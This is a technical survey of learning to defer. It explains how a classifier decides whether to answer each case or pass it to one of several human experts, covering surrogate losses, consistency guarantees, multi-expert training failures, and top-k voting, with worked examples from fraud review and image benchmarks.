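# Learning to defer: choosing among several experts, evaluating deferral systems, and the ethics of handing decisions to humans

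## What is learning to defer, and what does it assume about people?

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns whether to answer each case itself or pass it to an expert. The expert is usually a person, such as a radiologist or a content moderator, and sometimes another model. The approach suits work in which a model does well on most cases and people do better on some, often because they have information that the model lacks. It differs from AI advice, where a person sees the model's answer and then decides. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people rely too heavily on such advice when it is wrong. Under deferral, either the model or the person decides, so the person has no advice to rely on.

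Online fraud review, the running example in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022), illustrates the basic terms. A payment system receives thousands of purchases a day, and human analysts have time to review perhaps 5% of them. The *classifier* predicts whether a purchase is fraudulent. The *rejector* determines whether that prediction stands or the purchase goes to an analyst, who is the *expert*. *Coverage* is the share of purchases the classifier handles alone, here 95%, and the remaining 5% are the *deferred set*. A *deferral cost* is a penalty for each use of the analyst, whether or not the analyst is right.

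### From abstaining to deferring

The idea of a model that may decline to answer is much older. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system and the general relation between its error and rejection rates. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate the rule in modern terms. The designer sets a reject cost, and the system abstains whenever the expected loss of its best answer exceeds that cost. If every error counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is one minus the probability of the most likely label, so a reject cost of 0.30 makes the system abstain whenever its confidence is below 0.70.

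A reject cost is hard to set when errors and reviews are measured in different units, such as lost money and analysts' hours. Franc and colleagues therefore considered two other ways to pose the problem. One fixes the highest tolerable error rate on accepted cases and maximises coverage, and the other fixes coverage and minimises that error rate. They proved that all three problems have the same form of solution, in which the system accepts cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and rejects those above it. A fraud team that can review 5% of purchases can thus set the threshold from that figure, without setting a reject cost.

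Chow's rule ignores how well the person who receives the rejected cases handles them. It assigns every rejection the same cost, although an analyst may be excellent at spotting stolen cards and poor at spotting refund scams. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer, which replaces the fixed cost with the expert's own loss on each case. They also added a penalty for unequal error rates between groups. They proved that learning to defer reduces to Chow's setting when the expert's loss is the same on every case, with that constant plus the deferral cost acting as the reject cost. In their medical example, a model may be poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor who takes over may be worse. Abstaining would then make the diagnosis less reliable, however unsure the model is.

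Madras and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts because data on real decisions were hard to obtain. One test used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, to predict reoffending. The simulated expert was a second neural network that was also told whether the defendant had reoffended violently. The researchers then flipped its predictions for defendants below the mean age with a probability of 30%, which made it less accurate overall than the classifier. The best deferring systems still beat both the classifier and the expert working alone, because they sent the expert more of the older defendants. So an expert who is worse on average can still improve a system. The test is weaker evidence about people, because the researchers had built in the division of strengths that the system found.

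### The loss and the optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the loss for one expert as a plain count of errors, to which a deferral cost $c$ is easy to add:

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\big(\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]+c\big)\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the information the system has about a purchase, and $y$ is the ground truth, the label that counts as correct. The classifier's answer is $h(x)$ and the expert's is $m$. The rejector's output $r(x)$ is 1 for "defer" and 0 for "keep". The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all purchases. Only one of the two terms counts for any given purchase.

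The best rule follows from comparing those terms at a single $x$. If the classifier answers, the expected loss is one minus its chance of being right. If the expert answers, it is one minus the expert's chance of being right, plus $c$. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

$$P(m=y\mid x)\;-\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)\;>\;c .$$

The second probability is that of the most likely label, which is the best accuracy any classifier can reach at $x$. In words, the system should defer when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the classifier's by more than the deferral cost. The examples below apply this rule to two purchases, one of them at two different deferral costs.

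| Purchase | Classifier's chance of being right | Expert's chance of being right | Deferral cost | Expected loss if kept | Expected loss if deferred | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Keep |
| B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Defer |
| B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Keep |

The classifier is close to guessing on purchase A, but the analyst would do worse. On purchase B, the classifier is fairly sure, but the analyst is much surer. Chow's rule with a reject cost of 0.30 would make the wrong choice on both, rejecting A and keeping B. If the analyst then decided A, average accuracy over the two purchases would be 0.65, compared with 0.75 under the deferral rule with a deferral cost of zero. A deferral cost of 0.20 counts five reviews as equal to one wrong decision, so the analyst's 15-point advantage on B would be too small to justify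 a review.

Small gains in accuracy can take a lot of human work. Mozannar and Sontag ran one experiment on images labelled by many crowdworkers, and simulated an average annotator who was right about 95.2% of the time. Their system, trained without a penalty for deferring, reached 96.3% accuracy and deferred about 48% of the images. A simpler system, which estimated the classifier's and the annotator's confidence separately and compared them, reached 95.1% and deferred about 21%, less than half as many.

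The rule is also optimal only among systems that give each case to one party. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this limit with an artificial task in which the label depends on two features. The model sees one feature and the human sees the other, and neither can recover the label alone. Even an ideal rejector, which picks the correct answer whenever either party has it, falls short because nobody combines the two features. In *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), by contrast, the human makes every decision and the system learns which information to show.

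### Why training needs a surrogate loss

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the system has to learn from past cases that include both the ground truth and the expert's answer. Gradient-based training can't directly search for the classifier and rejector that make the fewest errors on those cases, because a small adjustment to a model usually changes no decision. The error count then stays the same, so its gradient doesn't show how to improve the model.

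Mozannar and colleagues proved that the search is also computationally hard for linear models. Even when some linear classifier and linear rejector together make no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does appreciably better than coin-flipping, unless NP equals RP. Most researchers believe that these two classes of computational problems are different. Without deferral, linear programming solves the corresponding problem efficiently.

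Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth objective that stands in for the error count. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "defer" as one more label. The model produces a score for each ordinary label and one for deferral, and a softmax turns the scores into shares $p$ that add up to 1. The loss on one case is

$$-\log p_y\;-\;\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}} .$$

When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, and training pushes up the share of the true label as in ordinary classification. When the expert was right, training also pushes up the share of deferral. At the minimum, each label's share equals its true probability divided by $1+P(m=y\mid x)$, and the share of deferral equals $P(m=y\mid x)$ divided by the same number. Because the divisor is the same, comparing shares is equivalent to comparing chances of being right. For purchase A, the best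 label's share is 0.37 and deferral's is 0.33, so the system keeps the decision. For purchase B, the shares are 0.41 and 0.49, so the system defers.

This property is called consistency: with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the surrogate loss yields the best deferral rule. With a less flexible model, a consistent loss can fall well short of the best result. Mozannar and colleagues trained linear models on 1,000 artificial cases for which the lowest achievable error was about 7.5%. The consistent loss of Mozannar and Sontag reached 21.4%. A new loss, designed to find an error-free classifier and deferral rule whenever the chosen type of model contains them, reached 17.8%. An exact search by integer programming reached 11.2%, but is practical only for datasets of moderate size. Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their new loss was also consistent, and left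 open whether any loss could offer both guarantees. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) supplied losses that do.

### Training in one stage or two

One-stage training fits the classifier and the rejector together. Two-stage training, as *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) defines it, starts with a classifier that is already trained and fits only the rejector.

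Training in one stage can help a classifier of limited capacity fit the cases it will keep. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. The expert is perfect on the larger group, whose pattern no straight line can capture. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and separates neither well. Trained jointly, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. In 200 similar simulated trials, joint training beat separately trained confidence scores by 6.4 points of accuracy on average, but only with a setting that let the classifier ignore cases the expert had got right. The advantage shrinks when the model has more capacity than it needs. On a set of about 25,000 tweets, with a simulated expert who made more errors on tweets in African-American English, joint training reached 92.9% accuracy and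 the separately trained scores reached 92.4%.

Two-stage training is simpler. With one expert and no deferral cost, the rejector's choice matters only when exactly one of the classifier and the expert is right. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) therefore reduces the task to predicting, for those cases, whether the expert is the one who is right. The optimal rule keeps its form when there is a deferral cost $c$. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) defers when the fixed classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than $c$. This rule is optimal for that classifier, but another classifier might work better with the same expert.

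A jointly trained classifier specialises, so it may be useless on the cases it normally defers, and accuracy figures do not show this. Leitão and colleagues point to two consequences for fraud review. If analysts are suddenly unavailable, the system has no usable fallback for those purchases. And analysts who normally consult the model's score as one piece of evidence would receive a meaningless number on the purchases they have to judge. Leitão and colleagues therefore recommend two-stage training. Mozannar and colleagues instead add a term to the one-stage loss that rewards the classifier for being right on every case, including deferred ones, but their loss is then no longer guaranteed to find an error-free pair.

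A deferral cost can also make the classifier underfit in one-stage training, meaning that it fails to learn patterns in the training data. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) reviews findings that a positive $c$ adds a term to common surrogate losses that spreads probability more evenly over the labels. One known remedy is to fit the rejector after the classifier.

### What the method assumes about people

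The standard method makes five assumptions about the expert and the data, and later sections test each one. Leitão and colleagues questioned most of them based on how fraud teams work in practice.

The method assumes one fixed expert. Madras and colleagues treat the human as an unknown function that training the model cannot change, and *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes the expert as already "trained" and possibly inconsistent. But a fraud team has several analysts, who may specialise in different kinds of fraud. They also learn, change their minds and face fraudsters who adapt.

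Learning to defer assumes that an expert has answered every training case. Analysts whose job is to check the hardest 5% of purchases cannot also label the other 95%. Mozannar and Sontag suggested predicting the missing answers from the recorded ones, but Leitão and colleagues object that this works only if the two sets of cases are alike. The sets differ here because analysts see the purchases on which the model was least confident. The problem recurs at every update, because a deferral system in use collects no human answers on the cases it decides itself. Two-stage training reduces the need for expert answers, since the classifier can learn from every purchase with a known outcome, including those no analyst checked.

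Learning to defer assumes that the ground truth is known. When an analyst declines a purchase as fraudulent, nobody learns whether the analyst was right, because a purchase can prove fraudulent only if it goes through. When experts supply the ground truth, they must be different people from the expert being assessed. In the chest X-ray example of Mozannar and colleagues, the correct label could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the expert is a single radiologist who took no part in it.

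The basic loss treats each case as if it were the only one, so it puts no limit on human time. If one analyst is better than the classifier and all the other analysts on every purchase, and the deferral cost is zero, the rule sends that analyst every purchase. A sensible manager would reserve the analyst for purchases on which the others are most likely to err. Raising the deferral cost reduces the total number of reviews, but a single cost does not account for how many purchases each analyst can handle in an afternoon.

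Finally, the method assumes that deferral leaves human accuracy unchanged. The loss uses an expert's recorded answer to predict what that expert would answer if the system deferred the case. But an analyst who sees only difficult purchases, or who knows that a model declined to decide them, could become more careful, more tired or more suspicious. Ruggieri and Pugnana knew of only one study of how a system that abstains affects the people who decide in its place.

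## How does a system choose among several experts, and why can more experts make it worse?

A fraud team with several analysts needs a rejector that decides whether to defer a purchase and to whom. The optimal rule extends to this case with almost no change. Training is harder because the standard losses can weaken the classifier as the team grows, even when every new analyst is good.

### One option for each expert

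Suppose there are $K$ labels and $J$ experts. The system chooses from an enlarged set of $K+J$ options, made up of the ordinary labels and one "defer to expert $j$" option for each expert. Fraud review with three analysts has five options: "fraud", "legitimate" and one for each analyst. Let $m_j$ be the answer of expert $j$ and $c_j$ the deferral cost of using that expert. The rejector's output $r(x)$ is 0 for "keep" and $j$ for "defer to expert $j$". The system loss is then

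$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\mathbb{1}[m_j\neq y]+c_j\big)\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=j]\Big]$$

For each input $x$, the system should compare the classifier's chance of being right, $\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$, with the value of each of the $J$ experts, and choose the largest. An expert's value is their chance of being right minus the cost of deferring to them, $P(m_j=y\mid x)-c_j$. Suppose the classifier has a 0.80 chance of being right about a purchase, and three analysts have chances of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. If only the third analyst has a deferral cost, of 0.10, the values are 0.80 for the classifier and 0.75, 0.90 and 0.85 for the analysts. The purchase should go to the second analyst, although the third is more accurate. Under this rule, adding an expert can never make the system worse, because it can ignore them.

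The surrogate loss follows from rewriting the system loss, as Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, showed. Write $a$ for the option the system picks and $C_j$ for the full cost of picking expert $j$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The loss on one case equals

$$\mathbb{1}[a\neq y]\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-C_j)\;\mathbb{1}[a\neq \text{defer}_j]\;-\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-C_j).$$

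If the system names the true label, the two sums cancel and the loss is 0. If it names a wrong label, the loss is 1. If it defers to expert $j$, the first term is 1, and the sums differ by $1-C_j$, which leaves $C_j$. The last sum doesn't depend on the system's choice, so training can drop it. The rest is a weighted count of ordinary classification errors in which several options can be "right" at once. Any standard smooth loss $\ell$ can replace each error count:

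$$\ell(y)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-C_j)\;\ell(\text{defer}_j).$$

With no deferral costs, each expert who was right on the case gets a weight of 1, and the others get 0. With one expert and the log loss, this is Mozannar and Sontag's loss.

Mao and colleagues also bounded how far an imperfectly trained system can fall short. If the model type is flexible enough and the surrogate loss, built on the log loss, is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, then the system loss with $J$ experts is within $\sqrt{2}\,(J+1)\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of its minimum. For $\epsilon=0.0001$, that allows a shortfall of 2.8 percentage points with one expert and 15.6 with ten. The guarantee weakens as experts are added, but it is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that real systems get worse.

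### Softmax or one-vs-all

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, gave the first two losses for several experts that came with a proof of consistency. They also proved that an earlier method, which learned a weight for the classifier and for each expert and followed the largest, was not consistent. Their softmax loss uses the log loss in the formula above:

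$$-\log p_y\;-\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\;\log p_{\text{defer}_j}.$$

Their one-vs-all loss replaces the single softmax with $K+J$ separate yes-or-no questions. The model estimates whether each label is the true one and whether each expert is right. A sigmoid function turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, and the log loss penalises each answer separately. In both versions, the system picks the option with the highest score.

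The two losses differ in how well they recover each expert's accuracy. That figure is useful beyond the decision itself, for instance to a manager who wants to know why a purchase went to one analyst and not another. Under one-vs-all, the sigmoid output for expert $j$ is the estimate of $P(m_j=y\mid x)$. Under softmax, the share for expert $j$ at the minimum is that expert's accuracy divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies, so recovering the accuracy takes another step:

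$$P(m_j=y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{defer}_j}}{1-\sum_{i=1}^{J}p_{\text{defer}_i}}.$$

Suppose two analysts are right 80% and 60% of the time on some type of purchase. The ideal softmax shares are 0.333 and 0.25, which the formula converts to 0.80 and 0.60. If training overshoots and gives the first analyst a share of 0.45, the formula gives 1.50 for that analyst, which is impossible as a probability, and 0.83 for the second, whose share was correct. An error about one expert spreads to all the others. One-vs-all estimates can't exceed 1, and an error in one doesn't affect the others.

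Verma and colleagues tested this with simulated experts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured calibration error, the average gap between an expert's estimated and actual accuracy. With 4 to 20 identical experts, the error was about 2% for one-vs-all and 4.5% for softmax. In another test, one of four experts always guessed at random while the other three improved. The softmax error for the random expert rose almost in step with the others' accuracy, so the system overestimated the random expert's accuracy. One-vs-all estimated it well throughout.

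Better estimates did not always lead to better decisions. One-vs-all had higher system accuracy with up to 12 experts, but softmax was ahead at 20 even though its calibration was still worse. This is possible because a system can choose well with inaccurate estimates, as long as the right option ranks first. On photographs of skin lesions and galaxies, again with simulated experts, the softmax system sometimes did worse than a classifier working alone, while the one-vs-all system never did. Something must have gone wrong in training the softmax system, because a system that can leave every case to its own classifier should do at least as well as that classifier.

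### Why extra experts weaken the classifier

*When More Experts Hurt* isolates the fault with an experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, 120 of which are dog breeds. Each simulated "dog expert" is right 85% of the time on its own five breeds and 75% of the time on other dogs, and guesses on everything else. No two experts share a speciality, so each new one adds knowledge. Yet as the pool grew from 4 experts to 20, the one-vs-all system's error rate rose from 45.8% to 66.6%, and the softmax system's rose from 42.7% to 48.0%. Both systems still classified more than 80% of the images themselves, so most of the added errors had to come from the classifier.

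The previous section described underfitting that a positive deferral cost causes. Here the cost is zero, and the explanation lies in the sum over experts. At the softmax minimum, each label's share is its true probability divided by $1+\sum_j P(m_j=y\mid x)$. That divisor grows with every competent expert, which flattens the labels. Take a case whose three labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with experts who are each right 80% of the time:

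| Experts | Divisor | Shares of the three labels | Gap between the top two | Share of each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.333, 0.167, 0.056 | 0.167 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.176, 0.088, 0.029 | 0.088 | 0.235 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.067, 0.033, 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.089 |

The first label still has twice the share of the second, and the order of the options is the same in every row. The loss is therefore still consistent, but with limited data a gap of 0.033 is much harder to detect than one of 0.167.

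*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the softmax loss changes with each score. If $n$ experts were right on a case, a training step raises the true label's score only while that label's share of the softmax probability is below $1/(n+1)$. With eight correct experts, training lowers the score once the share passes 0.11. The case's total effect on the scores is also multiplied by $n+1$, so training gives the most weight to cases that many experts get right and the least to cases that only the classifier could get right.

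For example, with 20 dog experts, about 15 are right on a typical dog photograph and almost none on any other, so a dog photograph gets roughly 16 times the weight of another photograph. Dogs make up 12% of the categories but would take about two-thirds of the total weight, even though they are the images that the classifier can hand over to the experts.

This account fits the softmax loss better than one-vs-all, which has no common divisor and, at its minimum, recovers the label probabilities without flattening them. *When More Experts Hurt* attributes both failures to the sum over experts, but flattening can't explain why one-vs-all failed far more badly on ImageNet. A possible cause is that the labels and experts share one network, so learning to answer twenty questions about experts for each image may interfere with learning about the labels.

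### Training on one correct expert

If the best expert for each case were known, the system could train on that expert alone and the divisor would never exceed 2. Substituting the expert the model scores highest makes the loss discontinuous. When a tiny change in the scores switches the top-scored expert from one who was right to one who was wrong, a whole term drops out of the loss, and gradient-based training can't handle such jumps.

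The remedy in *When More Experts Hurt*, named PiCCE for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert", narrows the choice to experts who were right. The training data already show who they were. In the softmax version the loss on one case is

$$-\log p_y\;-\;\log p_{\text{defer}_{j^*}},$$

where $j^*$ is the highest-scored expert among those who were right. If nobody was right, the second term is zero. When the top place passes from one correct expert to another, their scores are equal at that moment, so the loss doesn't jump.

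The divisor stays small because each case now rewards at most one expert, the highest-scoring of those who are right. The experts' probabilities of earning the reward therefore add up to the chance that at least one of them is right. The divisor is 1 plus that chance, so it is at most 2 however many experts there are. In the worked example, the gap between the top two labels can't fall below 0.15.

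The table gives the percentage of cases each system got wrong with the smallest and largest pools. MiceBone (images of mouse bone) and Chaoyang (tissue slides) include real annotators' answers.

| Data | Experts | Softmax | Softmax with PiCCE | One-vs-all | One-vs-all with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dog experts | 4 → 20 | 42.7 → 48.0 | 42.1 → 41.3 | 45.8 → 66.6 | 42.4 → 42.3 |
| MiceBone | 2 → 8 | 15.2 → 16.7 | 15.2 → 13.4 | 14.9 → 16.7 | 14.1 → 13.0 |
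| Chaoyang | 2 → 8 | 1.3 → 3.4 | 1.2 → 2.0 | 1.5 → 2.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

On ImageNet, PiCCE kept the 16 additional experts from making the system worse, but they brought almost no benefit. On MiceBone, extra annotators made the standard systems worse and the PiCCE systems better. With eight annotators, the softmax system also handled 61% of the images alone under PiCCE, against 44% with the standard loss. On Chaoyang, the softmax system still got worse with PiCCE as experts were added, though by less than with the standard loss. All these figures are averages over only three training runs.

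PiCCE's consistency proof needs a condition that the standard losses don't. There must be a single best expert at each $x$, and adding that expert to any group of the others must give a higher chance that at least one member is right than adding any other expert would. The condition can hold even if the best expert is weak on rare labels. In one example from the proof, the best expert is right 90% of the time on a label with probability 0.8 but only 40% of the time on two rare labels, where both other experts are right 90% of the time.

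It can fail when two weaker experts complement each other. Take 100 purchases that look identical to the model. Analysts B and C are each right on 60, and at least one of them is right on every purchase. Analyst A is right on 76: the 20 that B and C both get right, 28 of the 40 that B gets right and C misses, and 28 of the 40 that C gets right and B misses. The optimal rule ranks A above both colleagues. But PiCCE rewards only one correct expert per purchase, so its loss is lowest when the ranking concentrates the rewards on as few experts as possible. With A on top, the rewards split 76, 12 and 12, and the expert part of the softmax loss averages 0.717, apart from a constant. With B and C on top, the rewards split 60 and 40, and the average is 0.673. A perfectly trained system would therefore send the purchases to an analyst who is right 60% of the time instead of to A, who is right 76%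 of the time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so many teams that violate it will not be harmed. However, the condition is hard to check in advance for a real team.

### Scoring labels and experts separately

Montreuil and colleagues object to PiCCE for a different reason. When two experts are both right, PiCCE raises the score of the one already ahead and lowers the score of the other, so a small early lead can grow until the other expert never receives a case. In a synthetic test with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist for cases that both the specialist and a rival got right.

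They trace this fault and the flattening to the enlarged label set itself. Label probabilities must add up to 1, but experts' accuracies need not, since ten analysts can all be right at once. Their alternative, the decoupled loss, uses a softmax over the $K$ labels only and a separate sigmoid estimate $u_j$ for each expert:

$$-\log p_y\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\log u_j+\mathbb{1}[m_j\neq y]\log(1-u_j)\Big).$$

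The number $\lambda$ sets the experts' total weight in training, and dividing by $J$ keeps that total fixed as the team grows. At the minimum, $p$ equals the true label probabilities and each $u_j$ equals that expert's accuracy, so the system can compare them directly. Training raises the score of every correct expert, regardless of which others were right. One-vs-all already scores the experts separately, but it also treats each label as a separate question, so the estimated label probabilities need not add up to 1 during training.

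In a test on CIFAR-10 with 8 to 32 largely redundant simulated experts, the decoupled system classified about 92% of images correctly at every pool size, one point better than a classifier alone. As the pool grew, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 88.0% for one-vs-all and from 81.5% to 71.2% for softmax. PiCCE stayed at about 86%, consistent with the claim that it does not deteriorate as experts are added, but below the classifier alone. The classifier within the one-vs-all system also lost three points of accuracy as the pool grew, while the one in the decoupled system hardly changed. This is consistent with the idea that too many questions about experts interfere with learning the labels, although the two training losses also differ in other ways.

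The decoupled system's advantage nearly disappears with human answers. On CIFAR-10H, which adds many people's labels to CIFAR-10 images, it reached 96.2% with 5, 10 or 20 annotators. Softmax, one-vs-all and PiCCE all scored between 95.5% and 96.0%, and softmax did not get worse as annotators joined. The test was mild because Montreuil and colleagues froze the image network and trained only the final layer, so extra experts had little chance to damage the classifier. Different people also filled the same expert slot on different images, so no system could learn whom to trust, which is the main task of a rejector with several experts.

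The decoupled loss is proven consistent without any condition on how the experts overlap. Its bound has the same square-root form as the earlier one, with the constant $\max\{\sqrt{2},\sqrt{2J/\lambda}\}$. This constant doesn't depend on the number of experts $J$ if $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $J$. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed protects the classifier as experts are added, but the constant then eventually grows with $\sqrt{J}$. The bound also compares the surrogate loss with the best that any function could achieve, so it guarantees little for a small model that can't come close to that.

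### Guarantees for models of limited flexibility

Another property, realizable consistency, concerns limited models. If the chosen type of model includes a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, minimising a loss with this property finds such a pair, as with the one-expert losses in the previous section. The softmax and one-vs-all losses for several experts lack this property.

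Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) supplied a family of one-stage losses that have it. With no deferral costs, the simplest member is

$$1-\Big(p_y+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\;p_{\text{defer}_j}\Big).$$

The bracket is the total share of all the options that would have been right. When an error-free system exists, putting nearly all the share on correct options brings the loss close to zero. With several experts, the proof does not cover the log loss, which most practical training uses, because the log loss grows without limit as a share approaches zero. The simplest loss in the family is also consistent in the ordinary sense, and the constant in its bound is $K+J$.

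An error-free system is rarely possible on real data, and the gains there were small. Mao and colleagues used four image datasets and two simulated experts, each perfect on its own 30% of the classes. The 2025 loss beat the better of two earlier losses by 0.2 to 0.5 points of accuracy. It also deferred much more. On photographs of house numbers, its classifier kept 27% of the cases, compared with 65% and 79% under the earlier losses. If each deferral took a person's time, a gain of 0.2 points would hardly justify the extra deferrals.

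Any correct option satisfies this loss equally well on a given case, so its training signal is also weak when the model gives little weight to the correct options. In the CIFAR-10 test of Montreuil and colleagues, the classifier trained this way was right on about 11% of images, no better than guessing among ten classes, while the system as a whole scored 70%. With CIFAR-10H annotators, the classifier did no better, but system accuracy was about 95% because the annotators made up for its errors.

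Two-stage training avoids damaging the classifier, which is already fixed. In this setting, Mao and colleagues treat the classifier as one more expert. With two options, such as a classifier and one analyst, their loss is both consistent and realizable-consistent. If there are three or more options and the costs count only errors, the proofs of both properties require that at most one option is right on any case. A classifier and two competent analysts would break that requirement on most purchases, since all three usually agree. In experiments, the loss improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points over an earlier two-stage loss.

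The order of training may matter less than the loss. The decoupled loss splits into a label part and an expert part, so separate networks can be trained with it in one stage or two without changing the objective. Montreuil and colleagues found that the two schedules differed by less than 0.1 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. A single shared network scored slightly higher than separate networks under either schedule, at about 95.9% compared with 95.5%.

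### When one expert is best on most cases

Fixing the classifier does not solve expert imbalance. If one expert is the best choice for most cases, a rejector can do fairly well by sending every case to that expert, and may never learn when the others are better. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in two-stage systems whose experts are all fixed, pre-trained models.

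Their method, MILD, gives each expert $k$ a margin $\rho_k$ that sets how strongly training reacts when that expert's score is too low. If $f_k$ is the rejector's score for expert $k$ and $w_k$ is a reward that is higher when the expert's cost is lower, the loss on one case is

$$\sum_{k}w_k\;\log\sum_{i}\exp\!\Big(\frac{f_i-f_k}{\rho_k}\Big).$$

A small margin magnifies any shortfall in an expert's score, so rarely used experts get small margins and dominant ones get large margins. The theory suggests that, other things being equal, each margin should be proportional to the cube root of the number of cases on which that expert is the right choice, so an expert who is best eight times as often gets twice the margin. In practice, Cortes and colleagues then tune the margins on held-out data.

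They tested MILD on mathematics and history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The experts were three Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters. When only errors counted, the ideal rejector would use the largest model for 82.2% of questions. With an earlier two-stage loss, the rejector used it for 99.6%, and with MILD, 83.3%. But a rejector can match the ideal share and still send individual questions to the wrong model, and MILD's average loss was only slightly lower than the earlier method's, at 0.425 compared with 0.438, with a standard deviation of 0.080 for each.

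MILD made a bigger difference when the larger models had higher deferral costs. The earlier loss sent every question to the smallest model, although the largest was the best choice for 31.2% of them. MILD sent 17.9% to the largest, and the average loss fell from 0.928 to 0.813. The average loss was 0.884 with equal margins for all three experts, so the unequal margins accounted for much of the gain.

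Cortes and colleagues state a consistency bound with the constant $\sqrt{2}$ for any number of experts and any positive margins. A small example with unequal margins appears to contradict it. Suppose two experts are right 60% and 40% of the time on some type of case, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 and margins of 2 and 1. When their scores are equal, the loss pulls towards each expert in proportion to reward divided by margin, which is 0.3 for the better expert and 0.4 for the worse one. Minimising the loss therefore ranks the worse expert first, even with unlimited data. Equal margins would prevent this but would also remove the correction. It is safer to regard MILD as a deliberate tilt towards neglected experts than as a guaranteed way to find the best rule, and a team should check the effect of that tilt on held-out cases.

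The tilt also doesn't limit how many cases anyone receives, so human teams need explicit capacity limits as well.

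## When should several experts judge the same case?

The deferral rules described so far give each case to one party, so they ignore what the other experts know and, when a person takes over, the classifier's own prediction. Hospitals often have several experts judge the same case. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2025) gives the example of tumour boards, where radiologists, pathologists, oncologists and surgeons review a patient's case together. Whether extra opinions are worth getting depends on how accurate the experts are and how often they make the same mistakes.

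### What a vote can add

Suppose three fraud analysts are each right about 80% of purchases, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability $0.8^3=0.512$ and exactly two are right with probability $3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.384$, so the vote is right 89.6% of the time. If the analysts always err together, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as for one analyst. If they always agree on a random half of the purchases and judge the rest independently, the vote is right 84.8% of the time.

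A majority vote can also be wrong more often than any of the individual voters. The three analysts each err on 20% of purchases, but if exactly two of them are wrong every time an error occurs, the majority is wrong on 30% of purchases.

Each review has a deferral cost of $c$, so two extra reviews add $2c$. The independent analysts' vote gains 9.6 points over a single analyst, so it is worthwhile only if $c$ is below 0.048. For the analysts who share half their judgements, the limit is 0.024. A team with time to review 5% of purchases once can review only 1.7% of them three times. It could save reviews by asking two analysts first and calling the third only when they disagree. With independent errors, they disagree on 32% of purchases, so the same vote takes 2.32 reviews on average. The methods below instead choose all the experts before anyone has answered.

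### Asking the top few

Top-$k$ deferral sends each case to the $k$ options with the lowest expected cost. In two-stage training, the options are the experts and the fixed classifier. If $S$ is the chosen set, the loss in its simplest form is

$$\sum_{j\in S}\big(\mathbb{1}[m_j\neq y]+c_j\big).$$

The system ranks the options, takes the top $k$ and combines their answers by a vote or an average. The surrogate loss weights each option by the total cost of all the others. This loss doesn't depend on $k$, so a team can train the ranking once and change $k$ later. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the loss is consistent for every $k$.

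That guarantee covers the sum of the experts' individual errors, not the error of their majority vote. If two of three analysts are right, the vote is right, but the loss still counts one error. The loss also ignores whether experts make the same mistakes. Suppose three analysts who trained together are each right 82% of the time and always err together, while three others are each right 80% of the time and err independently. With $k=3$ and equal deferral costs, the optimal rule picks the first three, whose vote is right 82% of the time, although the other three's vote would be right 89.6% of the time.

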